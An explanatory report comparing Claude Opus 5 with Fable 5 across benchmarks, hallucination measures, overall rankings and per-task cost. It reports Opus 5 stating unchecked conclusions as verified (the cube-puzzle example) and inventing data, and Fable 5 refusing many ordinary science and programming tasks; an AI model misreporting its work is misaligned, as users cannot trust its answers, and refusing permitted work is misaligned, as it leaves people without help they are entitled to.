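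The broader HealthBench test, with 5,000 conversations, shows the same effect. Opus 5 scored 67.1% before the adjustment, ahead of Mythos 5 at 62.5%, and 57.8% after it. Vals AI's results, quoted by Mowshowitz, are more favorable, with Opus 5 ranking first on two other medical tests, at 91.0% on MedScribe and 63.6% on MedCode.

### Expert questions and web search

Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions that even specialists find difficult. Opus 5 and Fable 5 score too closely on it to show which is better. Without tools, Opus 5 trails by 0.2 points, or about five questions, and with web search and code it leads by 0.8 points, or about 20 questions.

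Artificial Analysis also found the two models level, with Opus 5 at 53%. In its launch tests of Fable 5 (2026), about 8% of all tasks fell back to Opus 4.8, mostly science questions from this exam and two other tests. Opus 4.8 is weaker on the exam, so Fable 5 might score slightly higher than Opus 5 without the classifiers that trigger the fallback.

A model with web access could also find the exam's answers online. Anthropic blocked pages known to discuss the questions and had Opus 4.8 review every transcript. It marked an answer wrong if the model appeared to have copied it from such a page.

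On BrowseComp, which tests web search more than memory, Opus 5 leads Fable 5 by 3.4 points. Teams of agents were faster and more accurate than single agents. In tests on a pre-release configuration, ten copies of Opus 5 finished almost six times as fast as one, but cost more.

### How accuracy and hallucinations can both rise

AA-Omniscience tests what a model knows when it can't look anything up. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. They tell the model to answer only if it is confident. A grader then marks each response as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. The two main measures are

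accuracy = correct answers / all questions

hallucination rate = incorrect answers / (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted)

The second formula leaves out every question the model got right. It measures the share of the remaining questions that the model answered incorrectly instead of giving a partial answer or admitting that it didn't know.

In Artificial Analysis' tests, Opus 5's accuracy was 7 points higher than Opus 4.8's, but its hallucination rate was also 14 points higher, at 50%. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* calls factual accuracy a weak spot. A 50% hallucination rate does not mean that half of the model's answers are false. An invented example with 200 questions shows how both measures can rise by these amounts.

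| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100 | 114 |
| Incorrect | 36 | 43 |
| Not attempted | 64 | 43 |
| Accuracy | 100/200 = 50% | 114/200 = 57% |
| Hallucination rate | 36/100 = 36% | 43/86 = 50% |
| Share of attempted answers that are wrong | 36/136 = 26% | 43/157 = 27% |

The newer model attempts 21 more questions and gets 14 of them right. It gives more wrong answers overall, but its answers are almost as likely to be correct as the older model's. The hallucination rate rises so sharply partly because its denominator excludes correct answers, and the newer model has more of them.

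Anthropic's results on the public questions suggest a similar trade-off. Compared with Opus 4.8, Opus 5 had 11% more correct answers and 6% more incorrect ones. If both figures are shares of all questions, about two-thirds of the additional answers were right, which is much better than blind guessing. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares two of its older models on another factual test. One declined to answer 52% of the questions and got 22% right and 26% wrong. The other answered almost all of them and got 24% right and 75% wrong.

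Whether Opus 5's extra attempts are worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. The benchmark's net score adds a point for each correct answer and subtracts one for each incorrect answer, so 11 gains outweigh six losses. If one wrong answer does more harm than about 1.8 right answers do good, the extra attempts make the model less useful. A person brainstorming may benefit from them, while a lawyer who can't easily check each answer probably won't.

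Opus 5 still has less factual knowledge than Fable 5, according to Artificial Analysis. But Fable 5 has a slightly higher hallucination rate. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much for 5.7 percent more* gives that rate as 55% in June.

A high hallucination rate isn't inevitable. Two later models, both Gemini 4, have rates of 4% on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a revised test without the easiest questions. Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy on that test, at 79%. A low hallucination rate alone doesn't mean a model is knowledgeable, since a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero.

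### Overconfidence outside the benchmark

Anthropic found similar behavior when it reviewed summaries of about 1.5 million training episodes. The clearest concern was that Opus 5 sometimes gave a confident final answer that its reasoning did not support. In one cube-folding puzzle, it chose option B in its private reasoning because B seemed typical for that kind of problem. It then told the user that only one option kept the diagonals consistent, without having checked them.

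Most of these cases involved mathematics. That matters for ArxivMath and RiemannBench because they check only the final answer, so a correct guess would get full credit. The Olympiad proofs are better evidence of sound reasoning because the judges had to accept every step.

People who used Opus 5 before its release also reported that it confidently made unsupported claims, sometimes with invented data, and often retracted them dramatically. According to a review by Mythos 5, a draft of Anthropic's findings understated this problem. Anthropic revised the draft and plans to develop better measures of overconfidence.

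Opus 5 got a nearly perfect score on an existing test of overconfidence, in which a colleague suggests a faulty command for an unfamiliar program and the model should read the documentation before running anything. In another test, with a flaw planted in the data or analysis code, Opus 5 noticed it every time.

These results don't necessarily conflict with the others. In both tests the model can inspect the documentation or the files, while in AA-Omniscience it has nothing to consult. Opus 5 may be careful when it can check its answers but guess too readily otherwise. That can't be the whole explanation, because the early users saw invented data in ordinary work. Still, its strong BrowseComp score suggests that people who need a reliable fact should let Opus 5 search for it and ask for the source.

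## How outside evaluators ranked Opus 5 overall

Three outside organizations that combine many tests into one overall score ranked the leading models differently in July 2026. Artificial Analysis ranked Opus 5 first, one point ahead of Fable 5. Vals AI ranked it second, just behind Fable 5, and Epoch AI ranked it behind both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The two Claude models are so close in all three rankings that the choice of tests can determine which ranks higher.

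| Ranking at launch | Opus 5 | Fable 5 | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 61 | 60 | Opus 5 |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 159 | 161 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Epoch index, software engineering only | 161 | 161 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Vals Index | 74.82% | Slightly higher | Fable 5 |

### Artificial Analysis: first by one point

The Intelligence Index is a weighted average. Artificial Analysis (2026) published the weights in June, five weeks before Opus 5 came out.

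| Test | Weight |
|---|---|
| GDPval-AA v2: professional documents | 20% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1: technical work in a terminal | 16% |
| τ³-Bench Banking: customer service with tools | 14% |
| Humanity's Last Exam: expert questions | 12% |
| AA-Omniscience: share of facts correct | 8% |
| SciCode: scientific programming | 8% |
| GPQA: graduate-level science | 6% |
| AA-LCR: reasoning over long documents | 6% |
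| CritPt: research problems in physics | 6% |
| AA-Omniscience: avoiding false answers | 4% |

GDPval-AA has the largest weight, and Opus 5 beat Fable 5 on it by 114 Elo points. An Elo rating has to become a percentage before it can enter the average. Mowshowitz lists 68% for Opus 5 and 62% for Fable 5, which fits the conversion that Artificial Analysis now publishes for AA-Briefcase:

percentage = (rating − 500) / 2000

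With this formula, Opus 5's lead over Fable 5 on GDPval-AA is 114/2000, or 5.7 percentage points. At a weight of 20%, that adds 1.1 points to Opus 5's index score, which accounts for its entire overall lead to within rounding. If GDPval-AA had counted for less and factual knowledge for more, Fable 5 could have come first.

Artificial Analysis described Opus 5 and Fable 5 as "effectively tied". Its published scores are whole numbers, so the real gap between the two could be anywhere from almost nothing to almost two points. The firm estimates that repeating the tests would usually move a score by less than a point in either direction, but that estimate doesn't cover the choice of tests and weights, which matters more here. Sol was close behind them at 59, followed by Kimi K3 at 57 and Opus 4.8 at 56.

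The firm also ranks coding agents, meaning a model together with the software it works in. Opus 5 in Claude Code and Sol in Codex tied for first place with 67 points each, according to The Decoder.

### Epoch AI: slightly behind Fable 5

Epoch AI's index has no fixed weights. It relies on item response theory, a statistical method that exam boards use to compare students who took different papers. The method estimates the capability of every model and the difficulty of every test together. In a simple form,

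expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the test's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose capability equals the difficulty of the test should score 50%.

This allows comparisons between models that have not all taken the same tests. It also gives little influence to nearly solved tests. For illustration, suppose *a* is 0.1. On a test with a difficulty of 160, models with capabilities of 159 and 161 would score 47.5% and 52.5%. On a test with a difficulty of 130, they would score 94.8% and 95.7%, a gap that a few lucky answers could erase.

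Epoch AI gives a range for most of its scores. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 126.2, with a range of 120.8 to 130.1. The ranges for three leading models from early 2024 are about six or seven points wide. If the range for Opus 5 is at all similar, its two-point deficit can't establish that Fable 5 is the better model. Some of the error cancels when two models are scored on the same tests, so the comparison is a little more reliable than the overlapping ranges suggest.

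Opus 5's small lead over Opus 4.8 on Epoch AI's index caused more argument. Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers, collected reactions on launch day. One critic complained that Opus 5 appeared only one point above its predecessor despite seeming much better at everything, and called for harder public benchmarks.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, has a score of 130, and Fable 5 reached 161 two years later. That is an average frontier gain of about 1.3 points a month, or one point every three weeks and a few days. Opus 5 came out eight weeks after Opus 4.8.

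One point probably does understate the improvement. Opus 5 doubled Opus 4.8's score on Frontier-Bench, and the gap between them on the Intelligence Index was five points. The index includes many older tests, which show less of this kind of gain because both models already do well on them. Harder benchmarks, which the critic requested, would address that problem. But users' impressions aren't a neutral measure either, since many early reactions came from people who mainly used the model for coding.

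### Vals AI: strong in finance and law, uneven elsewhere

The Vals Index emphasizes paid work in finance, law and software. Vals AI (2026) gave Opus 5 a launch score of 74.82%. According to Mowshowitz, this was slightly behind Fable 5 and only slightly ahead of Kimi K3.

Opus 5 did best on tests of specific professions. It ranked first on Finance Agent v2 with 58.6%, on Legal Research Bench with 55.29% and on Code Migration with 57.5%. It also led ProofBench, a mathematics test, with 78%. Vals AI's page for the model lists 29 rankings. Opus 5 is first in six, but 23rd of 145 models in one and 22nd of 24 in another. Its overall position therefore depends heavily on which tests the index includes.

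The effort setting also affects results. Vals AI ran nearly everything at max, but when it tested all five settings on Vibe Code Bench, where a model builds web applications, max wasn't the best choice.

| Effort setting | Opus 5 on Vibe Code Bench |
|---|---|
| Low | 76.7% |
| Medium | 82.0% |
| High | 89.8% |
| Xhigh | 88.3% |
| Max | 88.4% |

The Decoder reports that Vals AI found the two highest settings tend to produce more complicated programs with more errors. Fable 5 scored 90.35% on the same test, according to Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5*. Opus 5 trails it by about two points at the max setting and by half a point at high.

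On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Opus 5 also did better at the high setting than at max, because at max it spent so long on each attempt that it ran out of time for more. Vals AI used the high setting for its published score of 84.64%. Artificial Analysis measured 89% at max on the same benchmark, more than four points higher.

### How refusals and fallbacks affect the rankings

An evaluator can count a blocked request as a failure or let Opus 4.8 try instead. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes this as a choice between a "pure" test of the model and a "practical" one.

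Artificial Analysis and Vals AI both ran Fable 5 and Opus 5 with Opus 4.8 as the fallback. For Opus 5, Vals AI also published the scores with every fallback counted as a failure. This lowers its Terminal-Bench 2.1 score from 84.64% to 81.27%, but its Vals Index score only from 74.82% to 74.47%. If the whole change in the index comes from Terminal-Bench, that test has a weight of about

0.35 / 3.37 ≈ 10%

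Epoch AI's index draws on results from several sources, so the treatment of refusals may differ from one test to another.

The choice makes little difference for Opus 5 because the model rarely refused outside cybersecurity, but it can make a very large difference for Fable 5. Vals AI's results, quoted by Mowshowitz, include two clear examples.

| Test | Fable 5 refused | Opus 5 refused |
|---|---|---|
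| GPQA: graduate-level science | 42% | 0% |
| ProgramBench: rebuilding programs | 100% | 0% |

Without a fallback, Fable 5 would score zero on ProgramBench and at most 58% on GPQA, even if it answered every remaining question correctly. With a fallback, Opus 4.8 would do all the ProgramBench tasks credited to Fable 5. Neither method measures how well Fable 5 could do these tasks.

GPQA questions are mostly about biology, chemistry and physics. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* explains that biology and chemistry questions do not trigger a fallback on Opus 5, which would account for much of the difference. Vals AI found that Fable 5's fallbacks also affected MMLU Pro and MMMU, two broad tests of academic knowledge, so they were not limited to questions obviously related to weapons or hacking.

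Fallbacks could also have decided first place on the Intelligence Index. In June, about 8% of Fable 5's tasks went to Opus 4.8. If Fable 5 could have solved just one in eight of those tasks that Opus 4.8 failed, its score would have risen by roughly

0.08 × 1/8 = 0.01, or one point

That would have brought Fable 5 level with Opus 5. The calculation weights all tasks equally, unlike the index, but it shows how small a change would close the gap. Counting the fallbacks as failures would instead have lowered Fable 5's score and widened Opus 5's lead. A customer who can't use a fallback should therefore rate Opus 5 higher than the published ranking does, while someone interested in the underlying models should treat their order as unknown.

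### Smaller tests, Arena and METR

WeirdML tests whether models can write working code for unusual machine-learning problems. Its creator, Håvard Ihle, measured 91.8% for Opus 5 at max and 91.6% at high, compared with 91.9% for Fable 5 at max. Across both settings, Opus 5 set new best scores on 8 of the 17 tasks. The two models are again nearly tied, and Mowshowitz notes that scores are getting too close to the maximum for the test to remain useful.

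Opus 5 did unusually well at games and writing contests. In the card game Balatro, which a player wins by completing the eighth round, or ante, it reached antes 11, 9 and 10 on its first three attempts. One tester said it went well beyond Fable 5. In Lech Mazur's tests, Opus 5 came first in debate, first in short fiction by a wide margin, and second to Gemini 3.1 on an extended version of the *New York Times* word puzzle Connections. AI models often judge debate and fiction contests, so those two results may partly reflect the judges' preferences.

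Until early September, Opus 5 also led Vals AI's RSI Index, which has five autonomous AI research tasks. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports scores of 35.03% for the new leader and 32.10% for Opus 5.

Arena asks people to choose between two anonymous answers. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 dominates new industry benchmarks at a steep premium* reports that on 7 July, Fable 5 ranked first in all three of Arena's main categories: text, code and agents. Latent Space reported that Opus 5 had no rating on launch day, when Arena had published only first impressions. These votes reward a pleasant style as well as a correct answer, which could hurt Opus 5 because many users disliked its writing.

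METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has no figure for Opus 5, since its last listed update is from May. METR measures how long human experts take on more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and estimates the task length at which a model should succeed half the time. A figure might not have separated Opus 5 from Fable 5 anyway, because METR warns that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. It added that warning when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

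### Users who preferred Fable 5, and users who didn't

Mowshowitz collected dozens of reactions in the days after the launch. He himself thinks Opus 5 is very good at reasoning about the immediate problem and less good at keeping track of the whole project. He recommended it for well-defined tasks, including most coding, and Fable 5 for planning, conversation and supervising other models.

Several users described the same pattern. Ethan Mollick, who had early access, found that Opus 5 could match or beat Fable 5 on shorter tasks but was less ambitious on longer ones and delivered less complete work. Another user switched from Fable 5 to Opus 5 for coordinating a team of agents, to save on usage. He found Opus 5 disjointed in that role but still called it a great coder. A third compared Fable 5 to a grandmaster playing slow chess and Opus 5 to one playing blitz, quicker but more short-sighted.

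Dan Shipper of Every, a company that writes about AI and builds software with it, called Opus 5 a "hard model to love". In his team's tests, the model often stopped early or missed instructions when they added it to a detailed existing workflow. It did better when they started from scratch, and lower effort settings removed some of the annoying behavior.

Other people largely stopped using Fable 5. Nikita Sokolsky said he hardly used it anymore, and Matt Wigdahl moved all his work to Opus 5, planning to use Fable 5 only when he needed a bigger model. The software developer Theo found Opus 5's code slightly less attractive than Fable 5's but more likely to be correct. Latent Space quotes Mikhail Parakhin, who saw Opus 5 clearly beat Fable 5 in his own comparison, "for math and everything, really". He used best-of-n, which involves generating several answers and keeping the best, so it favors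 a model whose answers are good but inconsistent.

Max Leander initially considered Opus 5 a major improvement on Fable 5 for making games and videos, but he soon called it very unreliable and bad at producing anything specific. One reader of Mowshowitz's review found Opus 5 worse at coding than Opus 4.5, a much older model.

These are self-selected anecdotes from people with different tools, prompts and jobs, so counting them would not produce a ranking. But the complaint about long, open-ended work deserves some weight because several people made it independently and it fits other evidence. For example, an early version of Opus 5 got stuck checking its own work during Anthropic's 24-hour protein-design project.

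The indexes are poorly suited to detecting this weakness. Most of their tests set a task with a clear end, and even AA-Briefcase splits its long projects into separate runs. A model could therefore match Fable 5 on every test and still be worse at deciding what to do next on a project that lasts for days.

Some users thought Fable 5 had a depth that came from its larger size. Anthropic hasn't published the models' sizes, but Artificial Analysis treats Fable 5 as a larger class of model and wasn't surprised that it recalled more facts. The firm finds that factual accuracy generally rises with size among open-weight models. AA-Omniscience accuracy, the part of the firm's index most closely tied to size, made up only 8% of the index in July.

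### Why Opus 5's score fell from 61 to 44

Opus 5 held first place on the Intelligence Index for a little over five weeks. Its score rose to 63 on 6 August, when Artificial Analysis replaced some of the models that grade answers and updated the banking test. Fable 5.1 took the lead on 1 September, and the firm began rebuilding the index with harder tests.

| Date and version | Opus 5 | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Fable 5.1 |
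|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 July, version 4.1 | 61 | 60 | 59 | – |
| 1 September, version 4.1.1 | 63 | 62 | 61 | 66 |
| September, version 4.3 | 51 | 50 | 47 | 53 |
| Latest listing, version 5.0.1 | 44 | – | – | 50 |

Figures can be compared within a row but not between rows. Raschka (2026), who uses the index in a gallery of model designs, warns that scores from different versions of the index can reflect changes in the tests as well as in the models.

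One replacement shows how a score can fall while the model stays the same. For version 4.3, Artificial Analysis exchanged Terminal-Bench 2.1 for the harder Terminal-Bench 4.0 and kept the weight at 10%. Opus 5 had scored 89% on the old test and scored 49% on the new one. The change therefore took about four points off its index score:

(89 − 49) × 0.10 = 4

Version 5.0.1 gives equal weight to office work, coding, science and general knowledge. Its nine tests include a selection of hard CritPt physics problems, FrontierCode 2.0, and research tasks that a model carries out in a terminal. It no longer includes GDPval-AA, which accounted for Opus 5's lead in July.

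Opus 5 stayed one point ahead of Fable 5 in every version that lists both. This is better evidence than the July result alone, because version 4.3 uses a different mix of tests and puts 45% of its weight on tests with private questions or answers, compared with 20% in version 4.1. Familiarity with public questions is therefore less likely to explain the result. However, the versions share several tests, and one point is a very small lead.

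The timing of the rebuild is open to criticism. GPT-6 Astra initially performed about as well as Sol on the index, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks*. Within days, Artificial Analysis changed the tests twice, and its *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) then put Astra six points above Sol. The firm says it had been preparing the changes for months and had held them back to keep the index stable during major launches. Still, changing a ranking just after a surprising result makes the new result less independent. This matters less for Opus 5, because its position relative to Fable 5 and Sol did not change.

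Opus 5.5 took first place on 22 September, and Sonnet 5.5 entered in second place six days later, according to Artificial Analysis headlines. Fable 5.2 is also well ahead of Opus 5 on AA-Briefcase, the office-work test with the largest weight in the current index. Opus 5 now scores 44, the median for models that Artificial Analysis places in its price range.

Vals AI's score for Opus 5 has also fallen, from 74.82% at launch to 67.21% (±0.98 points) on its current page. Opus 5 still ranked second of 55 models in that listing.

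Artificial Analysis has since introduced a second overall measure, the Progress Index. The company's *AI Trends* describes it as an estimate based on item response theory, the same approach Epoch AI uses. Such an index can add harder benchmarks without starting a new scale, as long as enough models have been tested on both the old and new ones.

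## Half the token price, but not always half the cost

Opus 5 costs half as much per token as Fable 5, but the saving per task varies because the two models use different numbers of tokens, depending on the task and the effort setting. In the launch comparisons below, Opus 5 cost 19% to almost two-thirds less per task than Fable 5.

### What makes up the bill

*Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* (Hallie, 2026) explains that the model sets the price of each token, while effort influences how many tokens the model produces. Reading more files and running more checks adds output tokens, because the model's tool calls count as output. Effort doesn't cap the number of tokens, so a low setting doesn't guarantee a small bill.

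Input also costs money. At each step, the harness sends the model the whole conversation so far, including files and earlier results. Anthropic can cache (store) this text for reuse, and then charges a tenth of the normal input price each time the model rereads it. The table gives prices per million tokens, and Fable 5's cache prices come from Emergent's *Claude Fable 5 Pricing*.

| Type of token | Opus 5 | Fable 5 |
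|---|---|---|
| New input | $5.00 | $10.00 |
| Input written to the cache | $6.25 | $12.50 |
| Input read from the cache | $0.50 | $1.00 |
| Output | $25.00 | $50.00 |

Cached input is cheap, but agents read a lot of it. Vals AI's *Vibe Code Bench v1.1.1* lists an average of 50.67 million tokens and $33.88 for each web application Opus 5 built, or only $0.67 per million tokens. If the count covers every billed token, at least 96% of them must have been cached input, accounting for nearly three-quarters of the bill.

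### What a 26% saving implies

All four of Opus 5's prices are half of Fable 5's, so a simple formula compares the two bills:

Opus 5's cost / Fable 5's cost = 0.5 × (Opus 5's token use / Fable 5's token use)

Artificial Analysis measured an average cost per task of $2.03 for Opus 5 and $2.75 for Fable 5 on its Intelligence Index, with both models at max effort. Opus 5 cost 74% as much per task at half the price per token, so it used about 1.5 times as many tokens.

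Token use here is weighted by price, so one output token counts as much as 50 cached ones. Opus 5 therefore didn't necessarily write 1.5 times as much. It could also have taken more steps and reread the conversation more often.

The calculation also leaves out Fable 5's fallbacks to Opus 4.8, which costs half as much per token. If those fallbacks made up 8% of Fable 5's token use, its average price per token was 4% lower than the one in the formula, and the ratio falls from about 1.5 to 1.4.

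Vals AI found the same pattern on Vibe Code Bench. In comments that Mowshowitz quotes, it attributes the small saving there to Opus 5's much higher token use, and says this generally holds across its benchmarks.

CursorBench is an exception. At max effort, Cursor lists 61,838 tokens per task for Opus 5 and 103,525 for Fable 5. With 40% fewer tokens at half the price, Opus 5 should have been 70% cheaper, but it was only 52% cheaper. The listed tokens can't account for the full cost, because even at the output price they would come to only $1.55 of Opus 5's $8.23 per task. Most of the rest was probably cached input, which the model rereads at each step. Opus 5 took slightly more steps than Fable 5, 78 compared with 72, which would have added to that input.

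### The cost comparisons

Another coding test in the table, Senior SWE-Bench, checks that a code change works and is well written. *Senior SWE-Bench gets a promotion* (Ehrenberg, 2026) reports that Opus 5, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol all scored 34.7%, so their costs are easy to compare, though the cost figures cover only output tokens.

Anthropic's launch post says that Opus 5 beat Fable 5's best OSWorld 2.0 score at just over a third of the cost. *Claude Opus 5 vs Fable 5*, from claudefa.st, puts the cost of each model's top score at about $25 per task for Opus 5 and about $47 for Fable 5, a saving of just under half. Anthropic's figure therefore seems to come from a lower effort setting that still beat Fable 5.

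| Test and Opus 5's effort setting | Source | Opus 5 | Fable 5 | Saving | Implied token use, Fable 5 = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld 2.0, probably below max | Anthropic | Just over a third of Fable 5's cost | – | Almost two-thirds | About 0.7 |
| AA-Briefcase, high | Artificial Analysis | $10.41 | $22.30 | 53% | 0.9 |
| CursorBench 3.2, max | Cursor | $8.23 | $17.32 | 52% | 0.95 |
| AutomationBench, medium | Anthropic | $0.89 | More than twice as much | Over 50% | Below 1 |
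| OSWorld 2.0, top score | claudefa.st | About $25 | About $47 | 47% | 1.1 |
| Senior SWE-Bench, high | Ehrenberg | $1.80 | $2.98 | 40% | 1.2 (output only) |
| Intelligence Index, max | Artificial Analysis | $2.03 | $2.75 | 26% | 1.5 |
| AA-Briefcase, max | Artificial Analysis | $17.79 | $22.30 | 20% | 1.6 |
| Vibe Code Bench, max | Vals AI | $33.88 | $41.71 | 19% | 1.6 |

The three smallest savings all come from runs at max effort. Max effort doesn't always mean a small saving, as CursorBench shows, but the two AA-Briefcase rows show how much the effort setting can change the saving on a single test.

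### How much lower effort saves

Opus 5 still beat Fable 5 on AA-Briefcase at high effort, for less than half the money. Moving from max to high cut Opus 5's output by a third but its cost by 41%. Rereading may explain the difference. If each turn adds *k* tokens to the conversation, a task with *n* turns involves rereading

*k* × *n*(*n* − 1) / 2 tokens

Opus 5 averaged 103 turns at max and 76 at high, which is 26% fewer turns and, by this formula, 46% less rereading. A setting that finishes in fewer turns can therefore save more than the drop in output suggests.

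On AutomationBench, Opus 5 scored 24% at medium effort, at $0.89 per task, and 26% at max. On Vibe Code Bench, it scored slightly higher at high effort than at max, and cost less.

Cursor's results cover both models at every setting.

| Effort setting on CursorBench 3.2 | Opus 5 | Fable 5 | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | $8.23 | $17.32 | 52% |
| Xhigh | $7.35 | $11.73 | 37% |
| High | $3.91 | $8.77 | 55% |
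| Medium | $3.29 | $6.80 | 52% |
| Low | $2.55 | $4.46 | 43% |

Opus 5's cost rises most between the high and xhigh settings, by 88% for 2.6 more points. High is the default, and on this evidence it's a sensible one for coding.

Mowshowitz thinks the benchmarks use too high an effort setting, and that medium is usually enough for the tasks Opus 5 does best. The AutomationBench result supports him, but on AA-Briefcase, Opus 5 at medium scored about 100 points below Fable 5. Long projects with thousands of files seem to need at least high effort.

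### Rivals that cost less

Opus 5 compares less well on cost with models from other companies. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* puts GPT-5.6 Sol at $1.54 per Intelligence Index task, while a Hacker News commenter copied a figure of $1.04 from Artificial Analysis' site on launch day. The lower figure may leave out the charge for writing to the cache, which Cursor had to add to its own GPT-5.6 results. By either figure, Opus 5 cost at least 32% more than Sol and scored two points higher on the index. The same commenter lists Kimi K3 at $0.95, less than half Opus 5's cost.

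Sol also matched Opus 5's score on Senior SWE-Bench with $0.99 in output tokens, 45% less than Opus 5 spent. On ARC-AGI-3, however, Opus 5's record run cost less than Sol's much weaker one.

According to Artificial Analysis, Opus 5 gives the best value only near the top of the index. At lower effort settings, the GPT-5.6 family offers slightly better scores for the money. The pattern is similar on CursorBench, where OpenAI's smaller GPT-5.6 Terra scored 64.9% at $2.89 per task, while Opus 5 at medium effort scored 64.3% at $3.29. But no GPT-5.6 model scored above 67.2%, so a customer who wanted 69% or 70% needed a Claude model.

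These averages may not match a customer's bill. One Hacker News user expected Kimi K3 to cost about twice as much as Opus 4.8 on security audits, despite its lower token price, because it used so many tokens.

### Did Anthropic choose flattering figures?

Several Hacker News commenters accused Anthropic of cherry-picking its cost figures. One cited the Vals Index, where each test cost $2.90 with Opus 4.8 and $8.54 with Opus 5, although Anthropic had advertised much better performance "for the same cost as its predecessor."

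That phrase is true of the token price but misleading about the cost of a task at max effort. Opus 5 cost 13% more than Opus 4.8 on the Intelligence Index, 43% more on CursorBench and nearly three times as much on the Vals Index. The claim is more accurate at lower settings. Opus 5 at low effort slightly beat Opus 4.8's best CursorBench score for $2.55 instead of $5.77, and Artificial Analysis found that Opus 5 at high or xhigh could outperform Opus 4.8 for less money.

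The charge is partly true of the comparison with Fable 5 too. The launch post gives figures for the savings on CursorBench and OSWorld 2.0, and both are larger than the savings that Artificial Analysis (at max effort), Vals AI and Senior SWE-Bench measured. The post also promotes Opus 5's record on GDPval-AA, an Artificial Analysis test, but doesn't mention the 26% saving the same firm found on its index.

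But the CursorBench claim is accurate, and Cursor published the costs itself. Anthropic also published charts of score against cost at every effort setting, including some that make its rivals look good. One commenter was surprised that Anthropic released them, because he thought they showed Sol far ahead of Fable 5 on coding at every cost level.

The charts' cost comparisons may be off on several search and knowledge tests, because Anthropic used actual bills for Opus 5 but sometimes estimated the other models' costs by assuming how much input came from the cache. The other models would look too expensive if Anthropic assumed too little caching, or too cheap if it assumed too much. Anthropic doesn't say how large the error could be.

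Anthropic chose favorable examples but didn't misstate the ones that outsiders can check. Its critics also tended to quote figures from the max effort setting, where Opus 5 looks most expensive.

### When "half the price" holds

Opus 5 costs half as much as Fable 5 when both use the same number of input and output tokens. A job with a million input tokens and 200,000 output tokens costs $10 on Opus 5 and $20 on Fable 5. Opus 5 remains cheaper as long as it uses less than twice as many tokens, weighted by price. Short, fixed jobs, such as pulling the same ten facts out of every contract, come closest to half the cost because the model has little room to do extra work.

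Customers can also expect to save about half on agent work by running Opus 5 at high effort or below, if that is good enough for the task. At max effort on long, open-ended projects, they should expect to save closer to 20% to 25%. Opus 5 may also take longer than Fable 5. On Vibe Code Bench, it averaged 88 minutes per application, compared with 62 for Fable 5.

Fast mode runs Opus 5 about 2.5 times as fast at twice the price, so each token costs the same as on Fable 5 at normal speed. If Opus 5 still used 1.5 times as many tokens as Fable 5, the task would cost 1.5 times as much.

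Mowshowitz says Opus 5's price advantage is much larger for subscribers, who don't pay by the token. It was the strongest model in Claude Pro, the $20-a-month plan.

### Later Fable models cost less per task

Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released in September, still has input and output prices twice those of Opus 5. But it scored higher on Vals AI's test of autonomous AI research and cost 21% less, at $1,481 compared with $1,886. *Agents on Rails* (Kryukov and Petrov, 2026) also found Fable 5.1 cheaper than Opus 5 on its Rails tasks, with the same number of successful runs.

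Fable 5.1's cheaper caching helps explain this. In a small test by Firecrawl, it reread 1.69 million cached tokens for $0.42, or about $0.25 per million, half Opus 5's rate. Firecrawl also found that Opus 5 always cost less when the instructions were tightly specified.

In November, Anthropic priced Fable 5.2 at $8 for input and $40 for output, with cached input at $0.20, according to Amplifying. On Vibe Code Bench, Fable 5.2 cost $22.13 per application, 35% less than Opus 5, and scored 13 points higher.

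The newer Opus 5.5 can still be much cheaper than a Fable model. With both models at high effort on the Kotlin programming language's benchmark, Opus 5.5 solved slightly more tasks than Fable 5.1 and cost $0.84 per task, compared with $2.64 for Fable 5.1.
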